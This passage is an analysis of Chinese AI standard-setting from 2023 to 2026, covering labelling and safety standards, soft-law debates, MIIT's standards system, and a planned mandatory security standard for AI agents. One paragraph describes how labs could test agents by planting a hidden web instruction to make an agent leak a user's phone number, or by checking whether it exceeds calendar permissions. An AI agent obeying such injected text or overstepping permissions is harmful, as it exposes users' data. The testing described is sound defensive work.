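The timing also fits the alternative explanation, in which standards follow CAC's regulatory calendar, much better than it fits a plan that starts with white papers. The practice guide came ten days after the Interim Measures took effect, and SAC issued the mandatory standard within weeks of the final labelling measures. Standards still had some influence on the later law. CAC had 18 months' experience of the guide before it settled the final measures, and the decision to drop compulsory watermarks suggests that it learned something about what platforms could manage.

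A practical difference may also explain why the labelling standard became mandatory and the safety standard did not. Labels work only if every tool and platform writes the same fields in the same format. Safety assessment doesn't need that uniformity, and filing already lets CAC examine each service. Making the safety standard mandatory would add little control and make the standard slower to revise. CAC has not published its reasons, so this explanation is inferred from how the two systems work.

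### "Soft law first" and the missing AI law

Chinese lawyers have argued about soft law, meaning norms that guide conduct without state coercion, since well before generative AI. Luo Haocai, an administrative law scholar at Peking University, helped establish the subject in the 2000s by arguing that such norms deserve to count as law. Supporters of "soft law first" for AI argue that legislators don't yet understand the technology they would be regulating. Standards and guidelines, they say, are easier to change, and the state can turn the ones that work into law later.

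Others want a general statute that sets out rights, duties and regulators' powers in one place. Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, led the drafting of a scholars' proposal for an AI law, according to Geopolitechs. But the two camps overlap. Zhang is also listed as a drafter of TC260-003 and GB/T 45654, standards that work without a general law.

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft general AI law for submission to the NPC Standing Committee. The 2025 plan dropped it and referred only to legislative work on the healthy development of AI. The government may have wanted to avoid burdening an industry that competes with America's, or it may have failed to agree on a text, so the change is not clear evidence that it had come to prefer soft law. CAC's rules and TC260's documents therefore had to cover much of what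 a statute might have covered.

The main legal objection to this arrangement is that duties which exist only in practice are not subject to the checks on formal rules. A mandatory standard normally needs 60 days of public comment, but Digital Policy Alert's *TC 260 Practice Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023) records that consultation on the 2023 labelling guide opened on 8 August and had closed by 11 August. Filing raises a similar problem. China's Administrative Licensing Law does not allow a ministry to create a licence by its own rules, and the Interim Measures require only filing. But if officials can delay a service until its test results satisfy them, the filing works much like a licence.

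Publication has also been patchy. TC260 posted GB/T 45654 on its website about two months after SAC issued it. The standard refers to two companion standards, on data annotation and on training data, but in December 2025 CSET still could not find a public full text of either final version. Without the full text, companies can't sensibly comply with a standard and outsiders can't criticise it.

The best reply is that detailed standards limit officials as well as companies. Without a published pass mark, a reviewer could reject a chatbot for almost any reason under rules as broad as the Interim Measures. Companies also wanted the detail. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, a commentary on Chinese technology policy, describes the industry's frustration with vague regulations and suggests that a standard can matter more to compliance staff than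 the law itself. This answers the objection fairly well for large developers, many of which sat on the drafting groups. It is a much weaker answer for users and small firms. Companies, universities and state bodies drafted GB/T 45654, with no consumer group among them.

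## 2024 to 2026: a larger standards system and a mandatory standard for AI agents

### The 2024 standards system

While CAC and TC260 were linking standards to the filing of generative AI services, MIIT was leading the replacement of the 2020 standards system. MIIT and three other agencies issued the new one in mid-2024, with seven categories:

- basic standards, such as terminology and testing
- support, from data and chips to development frameworks
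- key technologies, including large models and AI agents
- products and services, such as robots and vehicles
- AI in manufacturing
- other industry uses, from farming to healthcare
- safety and governance

The January 2024 draft had only six categories. MIIT listed smart manufacturing there as one of 13 industry uses, but the final text gives manufacturing its own category, with eight headings. Safety and governance has two of the 50 headings in the final diagram. The number of headings is a poor measure of effort, but the wording also changed. In 2020 the agencies wanted safety standards to establish a compliance system for AI. In 2024 they wanted them to provide "safety and security assurance for the development of the AI industry", which is closer to what CESI wrote in 2018.

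The safety category is still broad, covering data, algorithm and model security, content labelling, fairness, and ethics review. The agencies did not indicate which of these subjects, if any, should have mandatory standards.

They set three targets for 2026: more than 50 new national and sector standards, more than 1,000 companies taking part in promoting and applying standards, and participation in at least 20 international standards. SESEC explains that the second target refers to companies attending official publicity sessions, so a firm could count towards it without changing any product.

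In the draft, MIIT set a fourth target, for at least 60 per cent of research projects on shared key technologies and on applications to produce standards. The final text contains only a commitment to link standards and innovation more closely. MIIT gave no reason for the change, but the quota would have rewarded researchers for writing standards even if nobody needed them.

### What the later counts include

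Officials have since published several totals, which count different things:

| Date | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 280 | 83 national and 197 sector standards, including planned ones |
| December 2025 | 344 | 136 national and 208 sector standards, including planned ones |
| August 2026 | "Nearly 200 key standards" | Not defined |
| November 2026 | 78 | International standards whose development China led |

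SESEC reported the first two totals, which come from SC42 and the national group that coordinates AI standards. The rise of 64 in six months shows how quickly committees planned new projects, but it doesn't measure how many new standards companies could use.

Xin Guobin, a vice minister of MIIT, gave the August figure at a press conference covered in Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). It is lower than the December total, probably because Xin was counting only finished standards. If so, China has very likely passed its target of 50, although some of the 200 may date from before 2024.

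The international total is far above the target of 20 partly because it covers much more than general AI standards. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), 49 of the 78 concern particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing, and 15 technical bodies worked on them. In the ISO/IEC AI subcommittee, Chinese experts have led six published standards and are leading five in preparation, according to SESEC's December 2025 report.

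None of these totals measures effects on developers' conduct, because a standard is counted whether or not anyone follows it. To show an effect, MIIT would need to report how many products laboratories had tested against a standard, how many had failed, and what their makers then changed.

### Guiding documents that may become binding

At SC42's December 2025 meetings, experts said that guiding documents (GB/Z) might become recommended or even mandatory standards after a pilot phase. This is still the clearest statement of a path from voluntary to binding rules. The experts were discussing nine documents on grading devices and nine on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as sending messages or buying goods.

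SESEC's account doesn't explain what would justify making a document mandatory. It also doesn't name the experts, so it is unclear whether any of them spoke for CESI, whose vice president, Fan Kefeng, presented SC42's work at the same meeting.

Seven of the agent documents deal with interconnection, meaning how agents from different companies find and use each other. For example, an agent booking a hotel room for a traveller would have an identity code, search for a hotel's agent, read a standard description of what that agent can do, and exchange messages with it in a common format. It could then call the hotel's booking software as a tool.

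SAMR released the interconnection series on 26 June 2026. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, reports that the series aims to create one identity management system for all AI agents, and that common components should also reduce development costs. Ma reports in a Chinese news article, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, that CESI led the drafting with more than 30 other organisations. Ma counts eight documents in the series, while Cao counts seven. Some 27 organisations, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom, joined the first pilot group in December 2025.

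On 8 May 2026, seven weeks before the release, CAC, MIIT and the state planning commission issued policy opinions on agents that called, among other things, for stronger implementation of the interconnection protocols. The protocols had no binding force, but a company that deals with these three powerful agencies has good reason to adopt them.

A pilot phase is useful because early drafts can be unrealistic. In April 2026, two SC42 working groups reviewed ten drafts on AI chips and computing, seven of them guiding documents. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) reports that one draft, on a common programming model for different chips, drew overwhelmingly negative feedback because its requirements exceeded what many major chipmakers could do. If SAC had made that draft mandatory, it would have barred much of the domestic industry from the market.

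### The mandatory standard for agents

On 27 June 2026, SAC ordered work on 29 mandatory national standards. Most concern machinery such as saws and farm trailers, but the first on the list is *General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application*. CAC is in charge of this standard, and TC260 is the technical committee. The named drafters are China Mobile, CESI and CNCERT/CC, the national centre for responding to network emergencies. SAC allowed 18 months for the work, longer than for any other standard in the order.

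If the 18 months cover the work up to the final draft, as the time limit usually does, that draft is due in late December 2027. Approval would take about two months, so SAC would issue the standard in early 2028. Companies would probably then have some time to prepare before it took effect.

TC260 does not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026, so the requirements are still unknown. The best description of their scope is in an article on Xinhua's website from the *People's Posts and Telecommunications News*, an industry newspaper, which says the standard will cover agents offered to the public. The newspaper argues that AI systems are now dangerous for what they do as well as what they write, and names four risks: leaked information, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools and departure from the user's intent. It expects the standard to give officials a legal basis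 for supervision, market access and testing.

Because every requirement in a mandatory standard must be verifiable, some of these risks will be easier to cover than others. A laboratory could give an agent permission to read a calendar but not to change it, and check whether the agent tries to delete an appointment. The laboratory could also plant a hidden instruction on a web page and see whether the agent sends the user's phone number to a stranger. Departure from intent is harder to test. If a user asks for a cheap flight and the agent books one that leaves at five in the morning and has two changes, reasonable testers could disagree about whether the agent failed.

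The standard also needs a legal basis for penalties. The May opinions are policy guidance, which does not normally create penalties. But the Cybersecurity Law already requires network products and services to meet mandatory national standards, so CAC may not need a new rule.

SESEC's *SAC Approves Key Mandatory Standards involving Intelligent and Connected Vehicles* describes a mandatory standard for driver-assistance systems that was approved at about the same time. That standard includes provisions for type approval, in which the authorities clear a vehicle model before anyone may sell it. China has no equivalent procedure for agents. CAC could create one, or it could add the new tests to the existing filing for generative AI services. The second option would be quicker and seems more likely.

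### How well the agent case fits the hypothesis

Agents have appeared in a national plan, in guiding documents and in a mandatory project, which looks like the four-step sequence. But the dates and the subjects do not fit it well:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 May | CAC, MIIT and the planning commission issue policy opinions on agents |
| 26 June | SAMR releases the interconnection documents |
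| 27 June | SAC orders the mandatory security standard |
| 1 July | TC260 issues security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents |
| 29 July | TC260 opens a consultation on a practice guide to agent interaction |

SAC ordered the mandatory standard one day after SAMR released the guiding documents, so it did not wait for pilot results to decide which of them should become binding. The 2024 system lists agents under key technologies, with items such as data interfaces and the division of tasks, and the interconnection series continues that work. The mandatory standard instead covers security, and CAC assigned it to TC260 rather than SC42.

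TC260's lighter documents came after the order. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* dates the first to 1 July. The draft practice guide of 29 July recommends safeguards such as identity authentication, access control and secure communication for interactions between agents and between agents and outside tools, according to MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026). MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* says the draft echoes the mandatory project.

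This evidence supports the explanation based on CAC's calendar. Regulators set a policy in May, SAC ordered a binding standard in June, and TC260 began to supply detail in July. Most companies will still deal with the voluntary texts first, because the mandatory one will take at least another year. TC260 can use that time to learn which safeguards work, as it did with content labels. Part of an interconnection document could also be added to the mandatory standard, for example if CAC decided that every public agent must carry an identity code. The SC42 experts described this kind of conversion, but no official has announced it.

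### CESI as author and tester

CESI can also influence developers through testing, which does not require a binding standard. Its LMBench benchmark draws on the GB/T 45288 series. The part of the series on testing, SAMR's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025), divides its measures into those that test a model's ability to understand material and those that test its ability to generate it.

CESI was assessing models before these standards existed. The Decoder's *China releases first four politically approved language models* reported that models from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and 360 Group had passed CESI's "compliance assessment". The aim was to create a directory of compliant models, much like the later whitelist for state-owned companies.

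SAMR announced in December 2025 that users of the tools had completed more than 1,000 evaluation tasks, calling models over 950,000 times. It said the tests had identified common problems, such as false statements and unsafe content, and had helped nearly 30 developers improve their technology. These figures come closer to measuring conduct than any count of standards does, but SAMR published no failure rate or before-and-after scores.

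The whitelist matters because state-owned companies are large customers. *Chinese AI* (2025), an analysis by the consultancy Sinolytics, counts 931 AI procurement projects by such companies in 2024, about ten times an earlier figure of 92. A manager choosing a model for a state oil company takes less personal risk by picking one on the list than one outside it. Government offices get no such help from the official guidance for their sector, which recommends no particular models or providers, as CSET notes in its translation, *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*.

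CESI plans to assess organisations as well as models. It has announced pilot assessments under GB/T 46347, the voluntary standard on managing AI risk, in the software, internet, finance and defence industries. Assessors score a company in six areas, from planning to review, and assign it a level. SESEC expects state-affiliated and large private firms to start asking their suppliers for these assessments, which could make the standard a condition of market access in practice. SESEC infers this from what it considers an established Chinese pattern, and the pilots have not yet confirmed this prediction.

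CESI has a conflict of interest because it helps to write standards and also carries out the tests. It gains work when a standard requires more testing, and it has little reason to publicise faults in its own methods. In July 2026 CESI released a second version of its benchmark suite, QiuSuo, jointly with Huawei, Baidu and several state bodies and companies, according to SESEC's *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai*. Huawei and Baidu both make models that the suite can test, which further complicates CESI's position.

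There are reasonable arguments for the arrangement. Drafters know what a requirement means, and if they also run the tests, they quickly learn when a requirement is unworkable. Developers understand how their systems fail, so excluding them would probably make the benchmark worse. China's national accreditation service has recognised the testing capability, which gives some assurance that the laboratory is competent. But accreditation does not establish that the test measures the right things. The rule barring drafters of a mandatory standard from its technical review also doesn't stop them from testing products later.

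The concern is therefore serious, although there is no public evidence that CESI has favoured anyone. Publishing the scores, the reasons for each listing and a procedure for appeals would address much of it. The problem will grow if CESI also tests products against the agent standard, because a failed test could then keep a product off the market, not just off a list.

### Other institutes under the same ministry

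CESI has competitors, including some within its own ministry. When MIIT planned its own AI committee, MIIT/TC1, in 2024, it placed the secretariat at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), another MIIT research institute. The committee lets MIIT develop new standards with less reliance on SAC.

CESI and CAICT work on overlapping subjects. In November 2026 CAICT and 19 other organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched a voluntary convention on AI agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight commitments, among them interoperability and stronger security, which CESI's interconnection series and the planned mandatory standard also address. Here too, the least binding document did not come first, since the convention was launched more than four months after SAC ordered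 the mandatory standard.

The competing organizations have also cooperated. CAICT took part in a CESI meeting on international standards in April 2026, and China Mobile drew on earlier work in both TC260 and MIIT/TC1 when it prepared the agent project.

In July 2026, a third MIIT institute, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began recruiting partners for its own safety benchmark, arguing that existing frameworks could not meet the needs of safety governance. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in GB/T 45654. The list is probably the same, in which case a voluntary standard written to support CAC's filing system is becoming the basis for tests outside that system.

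Rival testers make it harder for CESI to control the market, and a developer that distrusts one result can seek another. But all three institutes answer to MIIT, so their competition does not provide independent scrutiny of the ministry.

### Foreign firms

Foreign companies have a small part in drafting. Siemens was the only foreign enterprise that helped develop the first two parts of GB/T 45288, on general requirements and testing. The three drafters of the agent standard are all Chinese state bodies or state-owned companies. China Mobile, listed first among the lead drafters, also develops AI models, so it may have to comply with the standard itself.

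Foreign firms gain some access by joining working groups, and CESI has invited a few into international projects. Microsoft China and the German testing company TÜV SÜD joined CESI's partnership programme on trustworthy AI in July 2026. The programme explores standardisation practices but gives its members no vote on Chinese national standards.

Firms outside the drafting groups can comment on published drafts. When TC260 released its practice guides on agent interaction and AI browsers on 29 July, the American industry group USITO asked for comments (*TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines*, 2026). The consultation closed on 12 August, which gave foreign companies only two weeks to translate a technical draft, consult their engineers and agree on a response.

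A foreign developer that follows an international standard may still have to meet different requirements in China. Chinese experts are leading an ISO/IEC specification on the risks of generative AI, and Alibaba Cloud staff who contribute to it also proposed a Chinese national standard on the subject. They planned to use the ISO/IEC framework but rewrite the technical requirements for China. Many experts at SC42's December meeting wanted to publish the national version first, partly for a first-mover advantage.

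The agent standard should give outsiders a better chance to influence the text, because a mandatory draft must normally stay open for comment for at least 60 days. SAC has also ordered an English version, which SESEC reads as a sign that China wants to promote the standard abroad. The translation will help foreign firms most if it appears with the draft, while they can still ask for changes.
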